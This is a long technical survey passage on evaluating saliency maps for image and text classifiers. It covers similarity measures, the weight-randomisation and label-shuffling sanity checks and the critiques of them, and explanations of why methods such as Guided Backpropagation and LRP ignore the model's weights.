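With many retrained copies of a network, one can measure how much of a map stays the same across copies. Woerl and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each pixel's score over all copies, and define the signal-to-noise ratio as:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For example, suppose one copy gives two pixels scores of 3 and 1, and another copy gives them scores of 1 and −1. The pixel means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so the SNR is 2/√2, or about 1.4. An SNR of 1 means the variation between copies is as large as the average map. Two copies would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, because the expected cosine is roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²).

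SNR is never quite zero for a finite number of copies, because averaging n unrelated maps leaves about 1/√n of the noise. For 30 copies, pure noise has an SNR of about 0.18. SNR also does not show the structure of the noise, which is a more serious limitation. Fine speckle over a stable highlight and a highlight that moves around the image can give the same value. Woerl and colleagues point out this limitation and therefore also computed SSIM and looked at the maps themselves.

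Separability, which Watson and colleagues introduced, asks whether a simple classifier can tell which of two models a map came from. They compute maps from both models for the same set of images, label each map with its model, and train a logistic regression on them. If M is the classifier's accuracy, separability is:

S = 2|M − 0.5|

A classifier that guesses has accuracy M = 0.5 and separability S = 0. For two digit-recognition networks with different seeds, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, so S = 2 × (0.973 − 0.5) = 0.946. The consistency score is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs of models.

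Watson and colleagues chose a classifier because they considered cosine similarity and root mean squared error too insensitive to small but important changes. They also tried two statistical tests, but the p-values rounded to zero for every pair of different networks, so the tests could not rank the pairs. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, gave usable numbers but required an extra step to estimate the distribution of the scores.

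But a classifier can exploit differences that don't matter in practice. Suppose two models give identical maps, except that the second always adds 0.001 to a corner pixel that otherwise scores zero. A classifier that checks this pixel is right every time, so S = 1, although no user could see the difference. High separability means that a classifier can tell the models' maps apart, but the size of the difference must be measured separately.

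SSIM can also make the opposite error. If both models' maps are independent noise from the same distribution, a classifier cannot tell which model produced a new map, so S is about 0. SSIM is also about 0, which on its scale means the maps have nothing in common.

M may also be inflated because Watson and colleagues define it as training accuracy. When each map has more pixels than there are training maps, a linear classifier can usually separate any two sets of maps, even two sets of noise, so accuracy on new maps would be a safer measure. Their check of each network against itself gave M = 0.5, but it could not have revealed this problem because every map appeared twice with opposite labels, and no classifier can do better than chance on such data.

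### A case where the measures conflict

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) gives a clear example of conflicting measures. The model is a small vision transformer for medical images. It computes evidence for each class in each of 196 patches and averages it to get the logit, so it produces its own map, which Angelakis calls intrinsic, without a separate attribution method. Angelakis replaced all the network's weights with random values and compared the maps before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets.

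| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
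| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

RISE, in the last row, covers random parts of the image many times and scores each patch by how the output changes. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero means two maps are identical.

The intrinsic map hardly changed by cosine similarity, but only about two of its 20 highest-scoring patches were still among the top 20, the number expected by chance. The cosine similarity was high because the intrinsic map's scores are all positive and sum to 1. Any two such maps have a high cosine similarity if their scores vary little around the average, as in the example with noise of 0.2.

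The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. RISE maps were almost unchanged when measured by cosine similarity, but their top patches overlapped less than those of any other method. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine similarity, yet its top patches overlapped at more than twice the chance level. Angelakis writes that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly parameter-sensitive method under all four measures, but the table supports this only for cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence. By rank correlation and overlap, every method except plain attention rollout changed more than Integrated Gradients.

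### What to compare a score with

A similarity score means little without reference scores for maps that clearly should match or differ. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below 0.99. For a method that draws random samples, such as SmoothGrad or LIME, the maps from two runs on an unchanged network could also score below 0.99.

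The first comparison should therefore be between two runs of the method on the same model. If maps from two models are at least as similar as two maps from one model, the difference may come entirely from the method's randomness. This comparison identifies the method that outputs fresh noise, because its SSIM is about 0.009 whether or not the model changes. Binder and colleagues recommend using similarity only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has an effect, and not to rank the methods that pass. Fresh noise would pass that test too, unless the experimenter also ran the method twice on the same model. For a method without random steps, a repeat run gives identical maps, so a slightly altered model is a more informative comparison. Angelakis also converted the trained networks to 8-bit arithmetic, which changed only 0.02% of predictions. The intrinsic maps before and after conversion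 had an average cosine similarity of 0.99996 and a top-10% overlap of 0.969.

Comparing maps of different inputs reveals what all of a method's maps have in common. Many networks' maps favour the centre of the image, for instance, because photographers tend to put the subject there. If a trained network's maps for two unrelated photographs already have a cosine similarity of 0.96, then a similarity of 0.963 between the maps of one photograph before and after randomisation is no evidence that anything specific to the photograph survived. If maps of different photographs are much less alike, something about the photograph or the architecture has carried over to the randomised network.

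Comparing a map with a random one gives the chance level of similarity, which is not always zero. Adebayo and colleagues found an average HOG correlation of 0.078 between maps of uniform random numbers, though the other measures were close to zero. The random map should also be about as smooth as the real ones, because smoother maps have fewer independent values and their correlations vary more by chance. With n independent values, the correlation between two unrelated maps typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. That is 0.004 for pixel noise on a 224 × 224 image, but 0.07 for a 14 × 14 grid like Grad-CAM's, and more if neighbouring cells vary together. For a single image, a correlation of 0.1 would be far above chance for the pixel noise but unremarkable for the grid.

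A score is much easier to interpret when both ends of the scale are known. The intrinsic map's overlap after randomisation is 0.109, which is about 1% of the way from the score for unrelated maps (0.10) to the score for a nearly unchanged network (0.969).

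## Do maps tell a trained network from a randomised one?

The most common test of model sensitivity replaces a network's learned weights with random values and compares the maps before and after. A fully randomised network classifies no better than chance. If its map is the same as the trained network's, the map cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018, together with a companion test that uses shuffled training labels. Later researchers have mostly accepted the principle but disagree about how to run the tests and how much a result proves.

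### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the top layer, which computes the logits, and worked down, randomising one more layer at each step until no trained weights remained. After each step, they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

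The label-shuffling test compares a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on the same images after their labels have been randomly reassigned. Networks can memorise random labels, so those trained on shuffled labels still reached over 95% accuracy on their training images, but they did no better than chance on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

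The largest network in these experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Its five highest logits included the correct class for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one without convolutions. Both classified MNIST handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy, and versions of both classified clothing from Fashion MNIST. The random weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, but weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results. The label-shuffling test covered only the small networks.

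### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when either the weights or the labels were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, because their maps stayed almost the same on every architecture and dataset, whichever layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In the clearest example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a completely random one.

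Grad-CAM's pass is not entirely clear-cut. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of Inception v3 by SSIM, Grad-CAM's scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. This may be because SSIM is biased towards flat regions, which are common in Grad-CAM's smooth maps.

In the label-shuffling test, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights broke into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person looking at one could easily believe that the network had learned to read digits.

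Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps still showed a recognisable outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. But randomising the top layers was enough to scramble the signs of the scores, so the signed and unsigned rank correlations disagreed. Shuffling the training labels also changed the signs but left the shape of the digit visible, especially in MNIST images, where the background pixels are all zero.

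### Should the test keep the signs?

Integrated Gradients fails cascading randomisation if one compares absolute values and passes if one compares signed scores, according to Binder and colleagues' summary of a 2018 reply to an early version of the work. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the method's inventors, wrote the reply.

In Integrated Gradients, a positive score means that a pixel raised the logit compared with the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered the logit. A map with the same outline but scrambled signs is therefore a different explanation of the prediction, so the matching outline doesn't show that the method ignores the weights.

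The published version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both comparisons, and its remaining criticism is of how people read the maps. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, which hides the signs, the part of the map that changed. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours helps only partly, because someone who sees a single map cannot know which signs a properly trained network would have produced. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

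### Tasks on which a random network finds the right object

A different objection concerns the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit. With nothing else to respond to, an untrained network may well respond to the digit, which the correct map of the trained network also highlights. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show one object in the centre.

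Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both how the network is trained and which images the experimenter explains, so similar maps may be due to the images rather than the method. Their remedy is to average over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Λ is the effect of training on the map S, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that image x comes from task t. Differences with opposite signs could cancel in this sum, so it is safer to look at each task separately, as Yona and Greenfeld do in their experiments.

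They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to classify each image as complete or incomplete. For complete digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the object that each network was trained to identify.

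The most realistic task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Each pair had one object from each of two groups of five classes, and the label always named the object from the same group, here the espresso. A ResNet trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

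These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights in general. However, Yona and Greenfeld present example maps for the reader to judge by eye, and a method can respond to a large difference, such as which of two photographs matters, while missing smaller ones. On ordinary digits, we might expect a faithful map to show which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8, which a random network has not learned. The objection also does little to help an engineer who wants to debug the bone-age network, because the map would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

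### Why text gives a different result

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the cascading test on Inception and on BERT, a text transformer they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed two versions of Integrated Gradients. The "global" version, which is the usual one, multiplies the average slope by the distance between the input and the baseline. The "local" version omits this multiplication.

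For images, the multiplication made a large difference. Local maps looked random from the third randomisation step onwards, but global maps still resembled the photograph, and their SSIM with the original map was almost twice as high. For text, both versions changed so much that the median cosine similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was close to zero.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how images and text are encoded. The distance from the baseline does not depend on the weights, and in a photograph it contains the outlines of the objects. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers with no such visible pattern. To get one score per word, the software adds up these numbers' scores, and positive and negative scores cancel out.

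But part of the contrast may come from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. The signed rank correlation for images fell to about zero after the first step for both versions of the method, so by that measure Integrated Gradients passes on images as well as on text. Their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplication is useful either way, because the comparison shows how much of a heatmap is simply the photograph.

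Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that, after randomisation, the scores for Inception accounted much less well for how the output responded to changes in the input. They suggest that random weights made the network's function less smooth, so the software approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients less accurately. Replacing each ReLU with a smoother function reduced the error considerably. If they are right, some of the change in a map after randomisation is numerical error, and a method could pass the test partly because of that error rather than because it is sensitive to the model.

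### Should a faithful map survive in part?

All the objections so far rest on the premise that the map should change as much as possible when the network is randomised. Binder and colleagues argue that it should not when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still do what they did before.

They began with a contradiction between two tests of the same methods on three ImageNet networks. In cascading randomisation, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation and the LRP versions did much better in an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches, one after another, and measured how far the predicted probability fell.

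To explain the contradiction, Binder and colleagues divide the network into the trained lower layers φ and the randomised upper layers g:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does f, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In one experiment, they kept a VGG network up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it with five seeds. In the LRP maps, lake surfaces, grass and skin remained unimportant, while a fish's outline and a golf flagstick still stood out.

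Strongly activated regions also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations in the last trained layer is at least K times as large as another, and a neuron above them gets random weights that average zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution to that neuron, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most:

½ − arctan(K/γ)/π

Here γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. With K = 10 and equal numbers of small and large activations, the probability is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are 100 small activations for every large one, so the protection is weaker when strong activations are rare. For methods such as gradient times input, inputs that contribute more to a neuron also get larger scores, and the same regions are likely to dominate the map before and after randomisation.

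Skip connections preserve even more. A skip connection copies the input of a group of layers and adds it to their output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. If the layers above are roughly linear, the output is a sum of two parts:

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Randomising a layer in a residual network directly alters only the path through that layer, not the skip connection around it. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. They used LRP to separate the two paths' contributions to the map. The contribution from the random layer changed a great deal but was small, while the contribution from the skip connection barely changed. A method that produced a completely new map here would have exaggerated the change in the network.

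The argument is strong for networks that are only partly random. It does not justify a method whose maps stay the same when every weight is random, as with the bone-age X-ray, because φ then contains nothing that the network learned. The argument explains why the same regions stay important, but not why their scores for a particular class should stay the same. Randomising the top layer makes the logit for "golf ball" an arbitrary combination of features, so some features that counted for the class should now count against it.

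The occlusion results don't settle the question either. In a photograph with one main object, blurring that object will lower the probability for almost any competent network, so a method that outlined objects without using the weights could do well. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard because it creates unnatural images and its results depend on the kind of alteration. They value it because it tests the network that people actually use, rather than a randomised version that nobody would use.

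### Repairing the test

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test to try to fix these problems. One reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them, and the other doesn't use similarity scores, which favour noisy maps.

| | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps for each image | One per stage | Average over 50 noisy copies, at each stage | One before and one after |
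| Order of randomisation | Top layer down | Bottom layer up | All layers at once |
| Result | Similarity to the original map | Similarity to the original averaged map | Relative rise in entropy |

The smooth version starts from the lowest layer and works upwards. After each step, it computes a new averaged map for the same class and compares it with the original using SSIM.

Randomising from the bottom layer up answers the objection about preserved activations, because it destroys the features that all higher layers depend on. Hedström and colleagues tested the effect of the order separately on a VGG network and a ResNet. In both orders, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the chance level, as soon as one layer was random. But SSIM generally fell faster from the bottom up, and the gaps between methods were smaller. Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected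 by the weights, now changed noticeably. The methods' ranking changed only slightly, possibly because noisy maps still had an advantage under SSIM.

Averaging over noisy copies reduces some of that noise but requires at least 50 times as many maps. It also changes what the test evaluates, because the plain gradient becomes much like SmoothGrad. If users will see the noisy maps, a score for the smoothed ones may not apply to what they see.

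The efficient version measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises after full randomisation, so it needs only two maps per image. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain and its map should contain less information. Because every weight is random, the order of the layers no longer matters. Hedström and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad in this version, reversing one of the best-known results of the original test.

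That reversal is not enough to rehabilitate Guided Backpropagation, because the new ranking also has problems. Hedström and colleagues included a control method that returned random scores and should have ranked last. It ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked slightly below it. Entropy also depends on things unrelated to the weights, such as the size of the object in the photograph.

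Hedström and colleagues compared the reliability of the three versions by disturbing the images and the networks' weights. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a slight disturbance and different ones after a severe disturbance. Reliability was scored from 0 to 1. The efficient version scored highest in nine of 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the smooth version in the other seven, and the original in none. On handwritten digits the advantage was sometimes large, for example 0.740 for the efficient version against 0.600 for the original. On ImageNet the differences were often smaller than the variation between repetitions. For example, with one set of methods on the VGG network, the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

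### Recent uses

Researchers still use the original test to check new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a trained network into two networks with no negative weights. The difference between their outputs is exactly the original network's output. The paper then applies existing attribution methods to the pair. SplitLRP is its version of LRP, while SplitCAM and SplitGrad use slopes.

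Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of a VGG network, which turn its features into logits. SplitLRP maps hardly changed by two of three measures, with a rank correlation (with signs) of about 1.00 and a correlation of edge directions of about 0.99. By the third measure, SSIM, similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps changed much more than SplitLRP maps, and more than those of any established method in the comparison.

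The rank correlation of 1.00 means that the pixels kept their order of importance under SplitLRP, so the low SSIM must come from a change in the size or spread of the scores. Squaring the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, for instance, gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which changes the contrast but not the order. Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive to these layers and attribute this to the very large values that build up in a network without negative weights.

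The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so preserved activations could explain some of the similarity. But they don't explain well why the ranking of pixels stays almost exactly the same when the logit becomes a random combination of features. Yet SplitLRP did well on a test of whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. In its best configuration on the VGG network, it did so in 87% of images, compared with 46% for random maps. A map can therefore highlight the right object while revealing very little about how the network's last layers use it.

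Model size and pretraining may also affect how much a map depends on the weights. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights. They used five attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate the Shapley values of game theory. Networks pretrained on another large dataset generally had maps that depended more on the learned weights. But the maps of pretrained or larger networks were not consistently better at highlighting the regions that experts had marked.

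The effect of pretraining is difficult to separate from that of architecture in this study, because both vision transformers were pretrained and only two convolutional architectures appeared both with and without pretraining. One of the pretrained convolutional networks also did not finish learning on two of the three datasets. Still, like the SplitLRP results, these results show that how well a map finds an object is a separate property from how much it depends on the weights, so researchers have to test both.

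### What a pass or a fail proves

Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, provided that randomising them changes the map more than rerunning the method on the same network does. It does not show that the map describes the network correctly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* presents the tests as a minimum check to run before using a method.

A simple change can also make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step called "competition among labels" to existing methods. The step compares the gradients of all the logits, not just that of the chosen class, and sets the scores of some pixels to zero. Gradient times input and LRP both pass with this step added. The step may well improve the maps, as the paper suggests, but passing the checks isn't enough to show that. The paper also calls for subtler tests, because randomising a layer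 or the training labels changes a network drastically.

A method could easily separate a trained network from a random one and still miss the difference between two trained networks, which is the main limitation of passing this test for anyone comparing models. Summers and Dinneen's retrained copies gave the same label to about 89% of test images, whereas a randomised network would agree with a trained one on only about 10% of images in ten equally common classes.

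The meaning of a failed test depends on how much of the network was randomised. If the maps stay the same after full randomisation, when compared with their signs kept and using a measure that can detect the relevant changes, they cannot show what that network learned about those images. This holds even if the method works on another task, as Guided Backpropagation did with the espresso and the baboon. If only the upper layers were randomised, some similarity is expected, and the experimenter should first check how much the logits and the activations below them changed.

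Researchers can also disagree about whether the same method fails. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in Guided Backpropagation maps, while Hedström and colleagues measured some change for every method they tested and concluded that all of them pass if the test is yes-or-no. A very small change is enough to pass such a test, but an engineer looking at the two bone-age maps still could not tell which network had been trained.

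## Why do some methods largely ignore the model's weights?

Some attribution methods give nearly the same map for a trained network and a randomised one. This can happen because the method discards negative signals on the way back through the network, because it multiplies the result by the input, or because the architecture produces the same pattern with almost any weights. A bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues used exaggerated the effect for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug, which kept both methods' maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. But even with correct code, randomising only the later layers, which distinguish between classes, hardly changes a Guided Backpropagation map.

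### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. For a patch y of the image, the Guided Backpropagation map is a sum over the filters wᵢ:

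Σᵢ [vᵢ]⁺ × [wᵢ·y > 0] × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the weight from filter i to the logit, and [vᵢ]⁺ is vᵢ with negative values set to zero. The middle bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if not.

A filter responds when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the responding filters tend to add up to something like the patch. Take a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond. If both have a weight of 1 to the logit, the gradient is their sum, (2, 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch. If the weight of (1, −1) is −1 instead, the gradient is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signal and gives (1, 1), which still partly resembles the patch.

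With more filters, the parts that don't match the patch average out. If the weights have a standard deviation of c, the average over random filters is:

average of [w·y > 0] × w = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

This is the patch scaled to a fixed length, so the map recovers the pattern in each patch but not its exact contrast. The overlapping patches add up to an approximate copy of the photograph. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative vᵢ, which cancel on average. Nie and colleagues prove that this gradient approaches random noise in this network.

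The argument requires many small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels. In their experiments, 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable picture of a cat. A fully connected network, in which every neuron receives the whole image, produced only noise with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller image, it produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

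DeconvNet, an older method, also discards negative signals but ignores whether each neuron was active. It produced noise in the small convolutional network until Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. The signal then travelled back mainly through filters that had responded, and the cat became visible in the map.

In a trained network, the map copies only part of the input image. Many trained filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and higher layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of a VGG network up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers had them, using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers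 made almost no difference. The map thus depends on what the convolutional layers learned to filter out, but reveals very little about how the network turns the remaining features into a decision.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) shows that the random weights don't have to be normally distributed, as long as they favour no direction. On VGG, weights spread evenly around a ring produced maps that resembled the photograph about as closely as those from normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, gave a clearly worse match. The paper's theory also covers some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), because these also discard negative terms.

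### How the later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues give a different explanation for LRP. They study the z⁺ rule, which sends back only positive contributions and which two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, also use. Neuron i passes this share of its relevance to neuron j in the layer below:

[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

Here hⱼ is the activity of neuron j. The shares are never negative and form one matrix per layer. The method multiplies these matrices together to get from the logit to the pixels.

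For example, a network could have two neurons in every layer and use the same matrix at each layer, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron sends 40% and 60%. We can compare two opposite results from the later layers, one with all the relevance on the first neuron and one with all of it on the second.

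| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |

After four layers, the two maps are almost the same. Each layer mixes the columns of the product in positive proportions, so the columns can only move closer together. In the limit they all point in the same direction, and the product has rank one, meaning that it can be written as cγᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any relevance vector v from the layers above gives:

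cγᵀv = (γᵀv) × c

The number γᵀv can change the map's brightness or reverse its sign, but the pattern c stays the same. Since c depends on the lower layers, the argument explains why a map ignores the later layers, but not why it would ignore all the weights.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of the matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal if the corresponding neurons send their relevance to entirely separate neurons below. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. 1 × 1 convolutions never mix positions in the image, so the product converges separately at each position. Larger filters overlap, so the product converges across the whole image, but more slowly.

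Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They propagated two random relevance vectors back from a late layer and computed the cosine similarity of the results. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

Ordinary gradients do not converge in this way because their matrices contain negative numbers. For example, a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45°, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after any number of layers. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients, so they also avoid this convergence, as does the version of LRP that equals gradient times input. Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and most versions of SHAP avoid it because they do not propagate a signal back through the whole network.

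DeepLIFT, which compares activity with a baseline, avoids convergence because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts. Including negative contributions does not always prevent convergence, however. One common version of LRP weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1, and it still converged. Much larger weights prevented convergence but made the maps noisy.

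Using a non-converging rule for only the fully connected layers partly solves the problem. On VGG, the maps then changed after randomisation, but mainly by becoming brighter in some areas and darker in others, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

The theorem may also explain why the SplitLRP maps of Zimmermann and Loho hardly depended on the last three layers. SplitLRP works on networks with no negative weights, so it probably multiplies non-negative matrices too. SplitGrad and SplitCAM subtract an offset at each layer, which brings back negative numbers, and their maps depended much more on those layers.

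Zheng and colleagues object that the rank-one account does not cover Guided Backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues agree. Zheng and colleagues also object that the account wrongly predicts that no change to the top layers can matter. They set most of the weights in some layers to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had little effect. This shows that these methods can respond to some changes in the weights, and that random weights may be a poor test of whether they do. It doesn't refute the theorem, because matrices with so many zeros can violate its conditions.

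The same paper questions Binder and colleagues' proposal that large activations preserve a map during randomisation. Starting from the upper layers of VGG, the weakest 10% of non-zero activations produced maps that resembled the photograph about as closely as maps from the strongest 10%.

### What multiplying by the input does

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply a score that depends on the weights by the input or its distance from a baseline. The photograph can then dominate the map even if the gradients are random. Take four pixels and two unrelated gradients:

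x = (0, 0, 1, 10)

g₁ = (0.5, −0.9, 0.8, −0.3)

g₂ = (−0.7, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6)

The products are:

x × g₁ = (0, 0, 0.8, −3)

x × g₂ = (0, 0, −0.4, 6)

If we ignore the signs, both products rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. For the gradients alone, the rank correlation is −0.8, so the agreement comes entirely from the input. With the signs, the rank correlation of the products is −1, because the two non-zero scores have opposite signs in the two maps. In a large image with random signs, this correlation would be close to zero.

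How much the maps agree depends on how widely the pixel values vary compared with the gradients. For non-zero pixels, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log|x·g| = log|x| + log|g|

When two maps multiply the same image x by different gradients g, the log magnitude of each map is log|x| + log|g|, and both maps share the term log|x|. If the gradients are independent of the image and of each other, the correlation between the two sums is V_x/(V_x + V_g), where V_x and V_g are the variances of log|x| and log|g|. Equal variances give a correlation of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 requires V_x to be four times as large as V_g. Pixels with a value of zero make the maps even more alike because they score zero in every map. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the input dominated most in sparse images, such as handwritten digits on a black background.

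The effect disappears without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found this for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and several versions of SHAP. For a network trained on digits with shuffled labels, Integrated Gradients without the multiplication produced what looked like noise instead of the digit's shape. But without the multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so they measure something different.

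### How an untrained filter traces edges

Even a plain gradient can outline objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the results. Let a be 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the corresponding weights at the positions where a is 1:

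∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ a(i − k, j − l) × w(k, l)

Here k and l run from −1 to 1. The gradient depends on the image only through this 3 × 3 pattern of ones and zeros. In an evenly coloured region, the filter's output has the same sign everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient: either the sum of all the weights or zero. Near an edge, the sign can change from one position to the next, so pixels there can get different gradients.

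A row of pixels and a filter with three weights are enough to show this. In the table, the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and it stays constant beyond both ends of the table.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with filter (0.6, −0.9, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with filter (−0.6, 0.9, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |

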